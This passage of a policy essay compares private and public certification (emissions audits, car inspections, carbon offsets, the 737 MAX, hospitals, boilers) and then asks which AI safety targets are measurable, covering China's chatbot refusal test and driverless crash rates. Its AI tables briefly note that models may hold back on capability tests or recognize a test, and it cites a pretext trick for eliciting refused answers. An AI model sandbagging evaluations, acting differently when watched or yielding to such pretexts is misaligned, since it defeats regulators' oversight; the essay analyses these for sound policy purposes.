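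Nobody retested the cars, so Bennett and colleagues had to infer leniency from pass rates. They compared cars of the same make and model, adjusting for age, mileage, area and year, and found that each additional rival garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. The effect is small, but only 7 percent of cars failed, so each additional rival turned slightly more than one in every hundred failures into a pass. They estimate that local competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

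Garages with many neighbors might differ in other ways, so Bennett and colleagues checked whether the effect also appeared where competition shouldn't matter. Facilities that tested only their own organization's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not pass more cars when they had neighbors. There was also no clear effect for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. New garages, which still had to win customers, responded to rivals much more strongly than established ones. This pattern fits competition for customers, but Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't be sure of the cause, because garages choose where to open.

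Competition made it easier for a garage to lose a client, and the risk of losing a client is one side of the incentive inequality for certifiers. To deter cheating, the state carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits in 2010, revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109. Evidently this wasn't enough to make every garage strict.

New York also provides evidence on the question that the Gujarat experiment couldn't answer. Its garages received a fixed fee, but customers still chose among them, and the garages competed on leniency. Bennett and colleagues suggest that fixed prices may have made this worse by ruling out honest competition on price. So setting the certifier's fee probably does little if clients can still choose their certifier.

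Garages with more rivals were more likely to pass cars from 2000 and earlier, but competition made almost no difference for newer cars, which were allowed at most one incomplete check. This slightly stricter test seems to have removed most of the effect of competition, even though the same garages tested both groups of cars and customers still chose the garage. Inspectors can also cheat in other ways, and in Atlanta they passed 1,400 defective cars in five months by connecting the test equipment to a different car.

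### A wood stove limit with a loose test

The EPA limits particulates from new wood stoves and other home heaters under Section 111 of the Clean Air Act. A private, EPA-approved laboratory tests the model for the manufacturer, a private certifier reviews the work, and the EPA then certifies the model for sale.

In 2021, air pollution agencies from eight states reviewed the EPA's wood stove certification program and called it a "systemic failure", according to Energy News Network's *Report finds systemic failure in EPA wood stove tests* (2021). They warned that efforts to replace old stoves might be wasting money if the certified stoves weren't cleaner than the ones they replaced. The EPA's internal watchdog found in *The EPA's Residential Wood Heater Program Does Not Provide Reasonable Assurance* (2023) that the approved test methods were unclear and "allow too much flexibility", so tests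 might be inaccurate or unrepresentative of real use, and some certified heaters might exceed the limit.

How much a stove smokes depends on the wood, how someone loads it and how hard the fire burns. If the test method leaves those choices to the laboratory, the laboratory can follow the rules, report its results honestly and still pass a dirty stove, which is a different problem from the one in Gujarat. The limit looks precise, but two competent testers could get different results, and repeating the test might not settle who was right.

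The Timberjay's *Investigation raps EPA's wood burner testing* reports that regulators in Alaska and California also worried about relying on the EPA's certificates. A furnace manufacturer complained to the EPA for years that two competitors did not meet the standard. He had a commercial interest in saying so, but he based his claim on their test results.

In July 2023, ten states announced plans to sue the EPA over its testing program and its failure to review the limits on time, according to *10 states plan to sue EPA over standards for residential wood-burning stoves* (2023). The watchdog's follow-up report, *The EPA's Wood Heater Program* (2024), found that the EPA still lacked robust ways to monitor the laboratories, certifiers and manufacturers. The agency was working on most of the 2023 recommendations, but the one to observe certification tests remained open, according to a news release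 from the EPA Office of Inspector General. The watchdog also advised the agency to develop procedures for revoking laboratories' approval and heaters' certificates, according to the Alliance for Green Heat, an advocacy group. The EPA's head of enforcement replied that the agency was targeting possible violations and taking formal and informal action, E&E News reported in *EPA touts wood stove air emission compliance progress*.

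A measurable limit makes a false certificate detectable, but someone independent still has to check. Auditors in Gujarat had reported pollution readings for years before independent repeat tests showed how many were false. A government that delegates measurement has to keep enough staff and money to repeat some of the tests and act on the results.

### Certifiers and firms with reputations to protect

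The firms in these studies were mostly small. Each Gujarat plant had less than about $2 million in capital, and the New York garages were largely local businesses. Well-known companies and certifiers might behave better because they have more to lose from a scandal.

This has some support. Duflo and colleagues report evidence from a related study that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also expect reputation to work better in markets with few certifiers. But they note that in the United States, reports haven't stayed reliable without government oversight, even in very concentrated markets.

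Credit rating agencies are a useful comparison because they are few and well known. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake. Bennett and colleagues cite another study, which found that ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. Ratings are predictions, so they are harder to check than pollution readings, but being well known evidently didn't remove the agencies' incentive to please clients.

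Well-known manufacturers can also cheat, as Volkswagen did. After that scandal, researchers modeled the car industry and found that fierce competition led to more cheating, according to Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*.

A certifier with a good reputation has more to lose if it is caught, but it is no more likely to be caught. It also matters whose opinion the certifier cares about. A New York garage could become popular with drivers by passing their cars, but the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in which garage drivers used.

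It therefore can't be assumed that 29 percent of large companies' certificates would be false, as in Gujarat. The incentive behind the false certificates probably still applies, because a large company is also a valuable client. Random assignment may need adjusting, however. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should perhaps last longer than a year where an auditor needs a long time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing.

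## Private certifiers and targets that are hard to measure

Researchers exposed false audits in Gujarat by measuring the same chimneys again. With other targets, a second measurement is impossible or has to wait for years. If a certifier then approves something that fails, the certifier may have ignored good evidence, or the target may have been too vague for any inspector to judge whether it was met. Better incentives can correct carelessness or bias, but not a lack of evidence. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether a competent person with no stake in the result, applying the same rule on the same day, would have reached a different verdict.

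### Carbon offsets

An instrument in a chimney can measure a ton of carbon dioxide. A carbon offset is a credit for a ton that supposedly never reached the air, so someone has to estimate a baseline, meaning the emissions that would have occurred without the money from selling credits. The calculation is

avoided emissions = baseline − (project emissions + leakage)

where leakage is pollution that the project pushes elsewhere, for example when loggers move to the next forest.

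Suppose a company protects a forest and claims that loggers would otherwise have cleared 1,000 hectares. Satellite images show that they cleared 200, so the company claims credit for saving 800. If loggers would have cleared only 300 without the project, it saved 100 hectares, and seven-eighths of the credits are worthless. Anyone with satellite images can check how much forest the loggers cleared, but nobody can observe how much they would have cleared without the project.

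Before a carbon crediting program issues credits to a project, a third party approved by the program audits the project. The project's developer normally hires and pays the auditor. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combines 14 studies of 2,346 projects and estimates that 812 million of 972 million credits did not represent real reductions.

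| Type of project | Estimated share of credits that were real |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying SF6, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Giving households efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | None detected |
| Improved forest management in the United States | None detected |

Probst and colleagues counted "none detected" as zero, which may make their estimate of emission reductions slightly too low, since the studies could have missed a small effect. But they also made no deduction for forests that might later burn down or for tons that two projects both claimed, which could make it too high.

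The American forest projects show that a credit can be false even when an auditor properly confirms that the trees are there and the owner followed the rules. California's rules often set the baseline at the average carbon per hectare in similar forests nearby. Landowners who had cut less than average for decades earned credits without changing what they did. A state government wrote these rules, so the problem isn't limited to private standards.

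Measuring part of the calculation more accurately doesn't necessarily help. A factory can measure how much HFC-23 or SF6 it destroys, and usually has no reason to destroy either gas unless someone pays or forces it to. But the credits made waste gas valuable. Two HFC-23 plants produced less of it when they couldn't claim credits, and plants in Russia abruptly produced more when extra gas began to earn extra credits. Waste gas generation at the SF6 projects reached 85 times the standard international estimate. The plants did destroy the gas, but they would not have produced so much of it without the credits.

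Cookstoves are a more encouraging case for measurement, because the one crediting method that metered stove or fuel use directly carried the lowest risk of issuing too many credits. In an experiment in India, 40 percent of households that received an efficient stove kept using the old one as well, and firewood use did not fall detectably. Most crediting methods rely partly on surveys, and people may tell the surveyor what they think the developer wants to hear.

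Even researchers disagree about individual projects. Two academic teams studied the same 26 forest projects, and one estimated that 10.5 percent of the credits were real while the other estimated 18.5 percent. Both estimates cast doubt on the credits as a whole. But the correlation between the teams' estimates for individual projects was only 0.4, which means that one team's figures account for about 16 percent of the variation in the other's. A regulator trying to back-check an auditor's verdict on one forest would struggle to choose between the teams' answers.

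Probst and colleagues list auditors' thoroughness among the factors that determine a credit's quality, and stricter auditors could surely have rejected some of the more inflated baselines. But most of the paper's evidence concerns the rules that auditors had to apply. Public auditors would not have been paid by the developer, but they would have had to apply the same rules, and they still could not have measured what emissions would have been without the project.

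Crediting programs can stop accepting the projects with the least credible baselines. Verra and the Gold Standard, two large private programs, have done this for wind power projects in most countries. The Global Carbon Council, a newer program, still accepts them, so developers turned away by the other two can apply there instead.

### New Zealand's leaky buildings

New Zealand's performance-based building code took effect on January 1, 1993. Layton writes in *Regulating the Building Industry* that the government wanted to encourage innovation and make the building sector more efficient. The code required walls and roofs to keep out water that could cause "undue dampness". Owners could choose either the local council or an approved private certifier to check the work, and they paid for the check either way.

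Both councils and certifiers approved buildings that later rotted. *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012) cites an estimate by the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers of a NZ$11.3 billion liability. Other estimates went as high as NZ$33 billion, which assumes that 110,000 homes would need repair or replacement at an average cost of NZ$300,000.

Councils, which were public bodies, made the same mistake as the private certifiers. An inspector looking at a new wall had to predict whether it would still be dry years later, and neither public nor private inspectors had enough experience with the new materials to know. Private certifiers also had a reason to be lenient, because they had to attract customers. That may have contributed, but it doesn't explain the councils' mistake.

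*Weathertight buildings and performance based regulation* points to weak feedback as one reason inspectors didn't learn from their mistakes. Local authorities applied the code separately and had no effective way to pool what they learned. If a wall took five years to show damage, an inspector could approve similar walls for five years before finding out. The same analysis distinguishes risk, which people can estimate from experience, from uncertainty, which they lack the experience to estimate. Insurance and lawsuits might have made careless builders and certifiers pay, but insurers and courts also struggled to identify and price the main causes of leaks. A company that had built or certified a house might have closed by the time the owner noticed the damp, leaving the council as the only party worth suing.

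Councils and certifiers checked different buildings, so even with a complete count of leaks it would be hard to tell which did better. A back-check wouldn't have helped much at the time, because a second inspector would have had no more experience with the new walls than the first. A moisture specialist might have raised doubts earlier, which suggests that inspectors could have done better mainly by knowing more, rather than by being more independent.

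*Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation* explains that the government kept the performance-based approach when it reformed the system in 2004, but made it more conservative. The government evidently thought the approach could work if builders and inspectors had less room to experiment.

Other regulatory regimes have had problems like New Zealand's. *Regulatory regimes and accountability* (May 2007) examined regulation of results and of management systems in building and fire safety, food safety and nuclear power. It identified gaps in accountability that could weaken regulation and let firms gain subtle influence over their regulators. A loosely worded target gives officials more discretion, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the officials have used it well or merely gone along with the firm.

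### Boeing's 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees judge whether parts of the 737 MAX airliner met the agency's requirements. These employees, called "authorized representatives", were supposed to act on the FAA's behalf, but Boeing paid them, so the arrangement was closer to self-certification than to certification by a separate company.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing had added it because the plane's larger engines made it less stable in some conditions. The software relied on only one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors. When that sensor failed, MCAS kept pushing the nose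 down while the pilots tried to raise it, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

The people who judged compliance share some of the blame. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, describes four instances in which authorized representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function, which Boeing hoped would avoid extra certification work and pilot training. In 2016, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, but did not report them to the FAA. Those problems were central to both crashes.

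An authorized representative may risk a career rather than the loss of a client. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Representatives who felt pressured may have been more likely to respond, or more afraid to, so the true percentages could be lower or higher.

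The rules were also at fault. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds if the software activated unexpectedly. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing had no legal duty to tell the FAA. Both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. If they are right, an honest outside certifier could have passed the plane too, unless it had asked for more information than the rules required Boeing to provide.

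An outside certifier might still have made different judgments. Boeing, for example, did not classify MCAS as critical to safety, a classification that would have brought closer examination from the FAA. A second team could also have tested the pilots' reaction time and the software's dependence on one sensor before the plane carried passengers. The danger was therefore much easier to establish in advance than a leak in a New Zealand wall, provided the tester knew what to look for.

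Direct checking by a public agency would not necessarily have been better. FAA technical experts had judged some Boeing designs unsafe and in breach of the regulations, but FAA managers overruled them at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the agency's aviation safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 43 percent thought the FAA delegated too much certification to industry. The FAA grounded the plane after the second crash, but only once China, the European Union, Canada and others had done so.

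The House staff report looks mainly at what went wrong, and does so in hindsight, so it can't show how often authorized representatives stopped a dangerous design. It does show that an agency can have capable experts and still fail to act on their findings. Ending delegation would have moved more decisions to those experts, but their managers could still have overruled them.

### Privately accredited hospitals

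American hospitals allow a direct comparison of private and public inspectors. To receive payments from Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people, a hospital must either be accredited by an approved private organization or pass inspection by a state agency. About three-quarters pay for accreditation. One accreditor, the Joint Commission, has more than 80 percent of the market.

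*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that states inspected. It covered more than 4 million admissions of older patients for 15 common medical conditions and six types of surgery. The outcomes were deaths within 30 days of admission, readmissions within 30 days of discharge, and patients' ratings of their care in surveys.

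| | Accredited privately | Inspected by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Lam and colleagues conclude that accreditation was not associated with lower mortality, which is a little stronger than their evidence supports. Because they had planned four main comparisons, they required a *P* value below 0.0125 for each instead of the usual 0.05. The difference in deaths from medical conditions had a *P* value of 0.03, so it missed their threshold but would have met the usual one. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 8 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients at accredited hospitals. If accreditation caused a reduction of that size, it would matter to patients.

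The study can't show whether it did, because hospitals choose their inspector and the two groups differ greatly. About 93 percent of the state-inspected hospitals had fewer than 100 beds, compared with 34 percent of those the Joint Commission accredited. More than 60 percent of the state-inspected hospitals were rural, compared with 10 percent of the accredited ones. Lam and colleagues adjusted for these differences and for patients' age and illnesses, and compared hospitals within the same region. But Medicare's billing records contain little clinical detail, so some bias may remain. Lam and colleagues suspect that any such bias would favor accreditation, since hospitals with more money are probably more likely to pay for it.

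Porter reported in *Biased Against Accredited Hospitals?* that the Joint Commission rejected the conclusions and blamed flaws in the study's methods. In *Study on value of accreditation falls flat on methodology, patient focus*, Pellegrini (2019) objected that researchers should examine the outcomes that accreditation is designed to improve, and counted 135 of 170 published articles as favorable to accreditation or certification. This count gives weak and strong studies the same weight. Much of the earlier research also measured whether hospitals followed procedures that the Joint Commission emphasizes and inspects, and a hospital can get better at those procedures without saving more patients.

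Research on patients' health is more favorable to accreditation than Lam and colleagues' results alone suggest. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 15 studies with positive effects on clinical outcomes, five without positive effects, and none with a negative effect overall. Some of the studies compared hospitals that followed accreditation standards closely with hospitals that followed them poorly. These comparisons suggest that the standards have some connection with good care, but they don't show whether a private inspector enforces the standards better than a state one.

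Private and state inspectors may have produced similar results because they look at similar things. Both concentrate on whether a hospital has suitable staff, policies and procedures, and pay less attention to how many patients recover. Lam and colleagues describe state inspections as annual, but in 2003 states inspected only 21 percent of nonaccredited short-term hospitals, too few to reach each one every three years. If hospitals inspected that rarely have death rates similar to those of accredited hospitals, neither kind of inspection may do much to prevent deaths.

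Inspectors can still affect care during a visit. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined Joint Commission visits to 1,984 hospitals. Patients admitted in the week of a visit were less likely to die, but the death rate then returned to its previous level. This resembles the rise in air pollution on days without monitoring. Hospitals can apparently do better for a short time, but a certificate lasting up to three years doesn't make them sustain the improvement.

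The government could judge hospitals by their death rates instead, since it already has the records, but small hospitals have too few patients for those rates to be reliable. State-inspected hospitals in the study averaged 171 admissions. A hospital with that many admissions and a true death rate of 10.6 percent would have about 18 deaths on average, though chance alone could easily produce anything from 10 to 26. The government can use the records to compare groups of hospitals and to identify a large hospital that is doing badly. An inspector still has to judge the quality of care at a small one.

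### Steamboats, boilers and insurers

Supporters of private certification often cite steam boilers, where insurers took over much of the inspection. The insurers succeeded partly because of the earlier history of public inspection.

Congress first required federal inspection of steamboats in 1838, after a series of boiler explosions. Judges appointed the inspectors, who could not have a financial interest in building steamboats. The rule was sensible but left few qualified candidates, because most people who understood steamboats had a financial stake in them. The law required inspectors to make sure that boilers were safe and that boats carried "suitable" lifesaving equipment, but it defined neither "safe" nor "suitable", so one inspector might reject what another accepted. In 1852, the *Henry Clay* caught fire on the Hudson River with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats, and at least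 70 people died.

Congress responded within weeks by making the target more specific. The 1852 law listed permitted boiler materials, set the number of lifeboats and required inspectors to test each boiler with water pressure. But enforcement stayed in local hands. In 1865 a badly repaired boiler exploded on the *Sultana*, which was carrying more than 2,400 people, and over 1,700 died. The repair violated the 1852 law, which was better than the rule in place at the time of the *Henry Clay* disaster but weakly enforced. Congress created a single federal inspection service in 1871.

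Private insurers developed their own system for inspecting boilers on land. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, insured boilers and sent engineers to inspect them. Later the American Society of Mechanical Engineers wrote a detailed boiler code, and states adopted it into law. Many states now accept inspections by insurers' employees if the inspectors have passed an examination and hold a public commission.

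An inspector can test a boiler by filling it with water and raising the pressure above its normal working level. Water barely compresses, so a weak boiler usually leaks instead of exploding. Another inspector can repeat the test. In the nineteenth century, boilers also exploded often enough for insurers to learn which designs and repairs were dangerous.

Just as important, the insurer pays for the damage if it passes a faulty boiler that then explodes. Suppose a faulty boiler has a 2 percent chance of exploding in a year and would cause $500,000 of insured damage. The expected cost is $10,000 a year. An insurer that passes the boiler to keep a customer who pays a $3,000 annual premium loses $7,000 a year on average. A certifier that collects a fee but doesn't cover the damage would profit from passing the same boiler, at least until someone discovered the mistake.

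The insurer has this incentive only for damage the policy covers. If the boiler could cause $5 million of damage to people next door but the policy pays at most $500,000, the insurer has no direct financial reason to prevent the other $4.5 million. The incentive also depends on the insurer being able to estimate the chance of an explosion. New Zealand had insurance too, but insurers had no long record of how the new walls performed.

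It is hard to say how many explosions the insurers prevented. Better steel and designs would have reduced the number anyway, and owners who chose to buy insurance may have been more careful than others. The argument for insurer inspection rests mainly on the insurers' incentives and the practice's long survival, which are weaker evidence than an experiment.

### Testing electrical goods

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) relies on private laboratories to certify many electrical products that employers use. The best known is Underwriters Laboratories, which began in the 1890s with support from fire insurers. The manufacturer chooses and pays the laboratory, just as factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors.

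Several safeguards make this arrangement more reliable. OSHA recognizes a laboratory only for particular products and test standards, requires it to be independent of manufacturers, and audits its work. After certifying a product, the laboratory also inspects the factory to check that the products being made still match the sample it tested. A test standard might limit how much current leaks from a product's casing or how hot its surface gets. A rival, a customer or OSHA can buy another unit and repeat the test.

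These safeguards make it riskier for a certifier to please a client with a false certificate, though the incentive remains, because anyone can examine the thousands of identical products the certificate covers. Lytton's argument for private certification of fire safety is therefore strongest for products like these. It is weaker for a new kind of wall, because the next inspector would also have to guess how the wall will age.

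### Conditions that help a private certifier

The successful cases have more in common than private inspection:

| | When an error usually comes to light | Can a second person check beforehand? | Does the certifier pay for an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilers | When the boiler fails, which was once common | Yes, with a pressure test | Yes, up to the limit of the policy |
| Electrical goods | During use, often across many identical units | Yes, by testing another unit | Partly, through lawsuits or lost recognition |
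| Hospitals | Within weeks, but only across many patients | Partly, by reviewing procedures | Rarely |
| The 737 MAX | After 17 months of passenger service | Yes, but with Boeing's cooperation | Boeing did, but its representatives mostly did not |
| Leaky buildings | After years | Not reliably | Sometimes, if it was still in business |
| Carbon offsets | Possibly never | Not the baseline | Rarely |

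A government can change who pays for an error more easily than it can change how soon the error appears. It could require certifiers to carry insurance or post a bond that lasts as long as the danger. For leaky buildings, a bond lasting several years would at least have left money for repairs. A bond would achieve much less for carbon offsets, because a claimant would have to prove whether the forest would have been cut down without the offset.

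## Which AI safety targets can be measured in 2026

China sets numerical limits on how often a chatbot may give unwanted answers, and companies test their models against those limits. They are the closest equivalent in AI regulation to a limit on smokestack emissions. The current limits are in State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since November 1, 2025.

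### China's test for chatbots

The standard lists 31 kinds of unwanted content, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, leaks of trade secrets and grossly inaccurate medical information. A company builds three banks of test questions, updates them at least once a month and draws a random sample from each:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
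| General questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

Without the last row, a company could pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The questions a model should answer cover subjects such as Chinese history, ethnicity and gender, where an overcautious model would be most likely to refuse.

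Only the 90 percent figure is in the main text. The 95 and 5 percent figures are in an appendix marked "for reference". On refusals, the main text requires only that a model refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously invite illegal content, and answer all others.

*China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, by Bit Wise, describes how the 2024 draft was enforced. The standard was only a recommendation, but a company had to register its chatbot before offering it to the public and submit its test questions, blocked keywords and data-labeling rules. Companies could hire an outside agency to run the tests, but almost none did. The authorities then ran their own tests before approving the model. Provincial offices often demanded more than the standard did, and the technology company NetEase advised developers to show a refusal rate of at least 97 percent. China therefore combines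 self-testing with direct enforcement, and private certifiers play almost no part. The editors of the English translation add that competition among Chinese AI companies makes it unclear how enforceable the stricter parts of the final standard are.

A sample of 300 questions is too small to separate a model just below the 95 percent floor from one just above it. The model passes if it wrongly answers no more than 15 of the questions. If it refuses a proportion *r* of all such questions, and each question in the sample is an independent draw, its chance of passing is

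P(pass) = Σ C(300, *k*) × (1 − *r*)^*k* × *r*^(300 − *k*), for *k* from 0 to 15

where C(300, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* questions from 300.

| True refusal rate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 92% | 3% |
| 94% | 28% |
| 95% | 57% |
| 96% | 85% |
| 97% | 98% |

A model that refuses 94 percent of prohibited questions would pass more than a quarter of the time. If its developer drew three separate samples and submitted the best result, the chance of passing would rise to 63 percent. A developer whose model only just meets the floor has a 43 percent chance of failing an official test of the same size, which may be why NetEase recommends 97 percent. With one sample of 3,000 questions, the 94 percent model's chance of passing would fall to about 1 percent.

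The test also has weaknesses that a larger sample wouldn't fix. Each company writes its own questions, so 96 percent at one company may be easier to reach than 94 percent at another. The standard also suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, which would inflate the score if the company used the same questions for the official test.

Bit Wise also points out that the draft didn't require anyone to try to trick the model. In its hypothetical example, a chatbot refuses a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests but answers when the user claims to be studying foreign misinformation about them. Bit Wise notes that commercial Chinese models resist such simple tricks, partly because companies also filter what users type and what the model answers. The final standard requires companies to watch for malicious inputs but sets no numerical target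 for how well they must do it.

The 95 percent floor also treats all failures alike. A government may reasonably tolerate insults in 15 of 300 answers, but not 15 sets of working instructions for a weapon. According to Bit Wise, the refusal questions in the draft covered only political content and discrimination. The draft dropped guidance in an earlier technical document that developers should watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves or help create malware and biological weapons. The final list of 31 risks has no specific entry for any of these. China has shown that a government can run a numerical test for AI, but so far it has used the test mainly for censorship.

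### Six targets compared

The six requirements for a legible target produce very different results for different AI targets:

| Target | Defined quantity | Threshold | Link to harm | One firm responsible | Results in time | Hard to rig |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars' crash rate | Yes, with an agreed definition of a crash | Human drivers' rate | Direct | Usually | Yes for injuries, no for deaths | Fairly, because police and insurers keep records too |
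| Refusal of prohibited requests | Yes, for a fixed set of questions | 95% in China | Weak against determined users | Yes | Yes | No, if the firm writes the questions |
| Dangerous cyber and biological capability | Cyber mostly, biological partly | Developers set their own | Plausible but uncertain | Partly, since attackers use other tools too | Cyber yes, biological often not | Only partly, since a model can cheat or hold back |
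| Strength of misuse safeguards | Partly, as the effort needed to break them | None agreed | Fairly strong | Yes | Yes, but results go out of date | Fairly, with independent testers |
| Security of model weights | Precautions yes, thefts often unseen | Possible for precautions | Depends on the model | Yes | Yes for precautions, too late for thefts | Fairly, with surprise break-in attempts |
| Staying within authorized scope | Only with explicit permissions | None agreed | Varies from trivial to severe | Usually | Yes, if someone monitors the model | No, since a model may recognize a test |

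(Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's controls.)

Only the target in the first row can be measured almost as directly as emissions from a chimney. For the other targets, regulators can fairly easily define something to count, but the count may be only weakly related to the danger.

### Crash rates of driverless cars

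Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five American metropolitan areas, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| An airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
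| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on about 3 Waymo crashes, compared with about 58 expected at the human rate over the same distance. With so few crashes, luck may have lowered the count, but even if Waymo's true rate were 9 crashes over that distance, it would be about 85 percent below the human rate.

Waymo wants these figures to look good, but outsiders can check many of them because Waymo must report crashes to NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, and publishes the identification number of every report it counted. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Property-damage claims were 88 percent lower than for human drivers and injury claims were 92 percent lower. The differences were almost as large when Waymo was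 compared with people driving new cars. Waymo also collaborated on that study, but insurers have their own reasons to count claims correctly.

Mileage is harder for an outsider to check. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) could include every company that reports driverless crashes only by comparing types of crash, because calculating crash rates would have required mileage. A bill in Congress would require manufacturers to report mileage quarterly, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*.

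Even a crash rate needs a careful definition. American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so a regulator should compare its rate with the rate for crashed vehicles. If the regulator used the rate for crashes instead, a fleet as safe as the average human driver would look almost 80 percent more dangerous.

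People also fail to report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises human drivers' injury-crash rate to account for them. Without the adjustment, its 82 percent advantage would be roughly 74 percent. Reported driverless crashes could also fall without the cars becoming any safer, because NHTSA has added a property-damage threshold for reporting less severe ones.

Deaths are too rare to measure well. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to compare its fatal crash rate with that of human drivers. A 2022 European Union regulation suggested a limit of 1 death per 10 million hours of operation for driverless vehicles, though manufacturers could use another measure. By the rule of three, a fleet would need about 30 million hours without a death to show that it met this limit. At an average of 20 miles per hour, that is 600 million miles, more than twice the distance Waymo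 has driven.

Common crashes reveal a problem much sooner than rare ones. Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week at Waymo's injury rate, and a software update doubles that rate. In four weeks, the company would expect about 21 injury crashes instead of 11, which should be enough to prompt an investigation. It would expect fewer than one serious-injury crash in that time, even if the rate of those crashes doubled too. A regulator could therefore use injury crashes as a proxy for deaths, as long as an update didn't make minor crashes rarer and fatal ones more common.

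Tests before a car reaches the road can at least catch bad driving systems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested an open-source driving system in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. Testers can detect a crash rate that high with very little driving, but they need hundreds of millions of miles to prove that a good system is safe.

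The EU regulation also sets numerical tests for parts of safe driving. For example, a vehicle traveling at up to 60 kilometers per hour must avoid a clearly visible pedestrian who walks into its path at up to 5 kilometers per hour. If something hides the pedestrian, the vehicle must slow down by at least 20 kilometers per hour before impact. An inspector can repeat these tests on a track. The regulation requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management as well, because no list of scenarios covers everything that happens on a road.

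A crash rate also misses harms that don't involve a crash. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told companies to stop their cars from getting in the way of emergency crews (Transport Topics, 2026). A car that blocks a fire engine may contribute to a death without touching anyone. NHTSA says it is developing safety performance rules for driverless vehicles (Just Auto). The agency could count blocked emergency vehicles as a separate measure.

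### Incidents per million uses and total incidents

A limit on crashes per million miles lets total harm grow with use, as does a limit on pounds of pollution per megawatt-hour. A company with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles has 67 a year if it drives 100 million miles and 670 if it drives a billion, yet it complies equally in both cases. A cap of 67 crashes a year would require it to cut its crash rate to a tenth before it could drive ten times as far.

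*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) found that total reported incidents involving driverless cars rose slightly over time while incidents per million miles fell, though either trend could have been chance. The paper's rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles is a poor guide to how dangerous the cars are because it combines incidents from several jurisdictions with mileage from California alone.

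For driverless cars, a limit on the injury rate makes more sense than a cap on total injuries. Most of their miles presumably replace miles that people would otherwise have driven, so total injuries on the road can fall while Waymo's total rises. A cap might keep the safer cars off the road.

The same reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot that helps someone commit a crime. Suppose a chatbot has 100 billion conversations a year and the law allows one seriously harmful answer per million conversations. The chatbot may then give 100,000 such answers a year. If use doubles, it may give 200,000, and the additional harmless conversations don't help the additional victims. With an annual cap of 100,000, the rate would have to fall to one per 2 million when use doubled.

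| Conversations per year | Harmful answers under a limit of 1 per million | Rate needed to stay under a cap of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 100,000 | 1 per million |
| 200 billion | 200,000 | 0.5 per million |
| 1 trillion | 1,000,000 | 0.1 per million |

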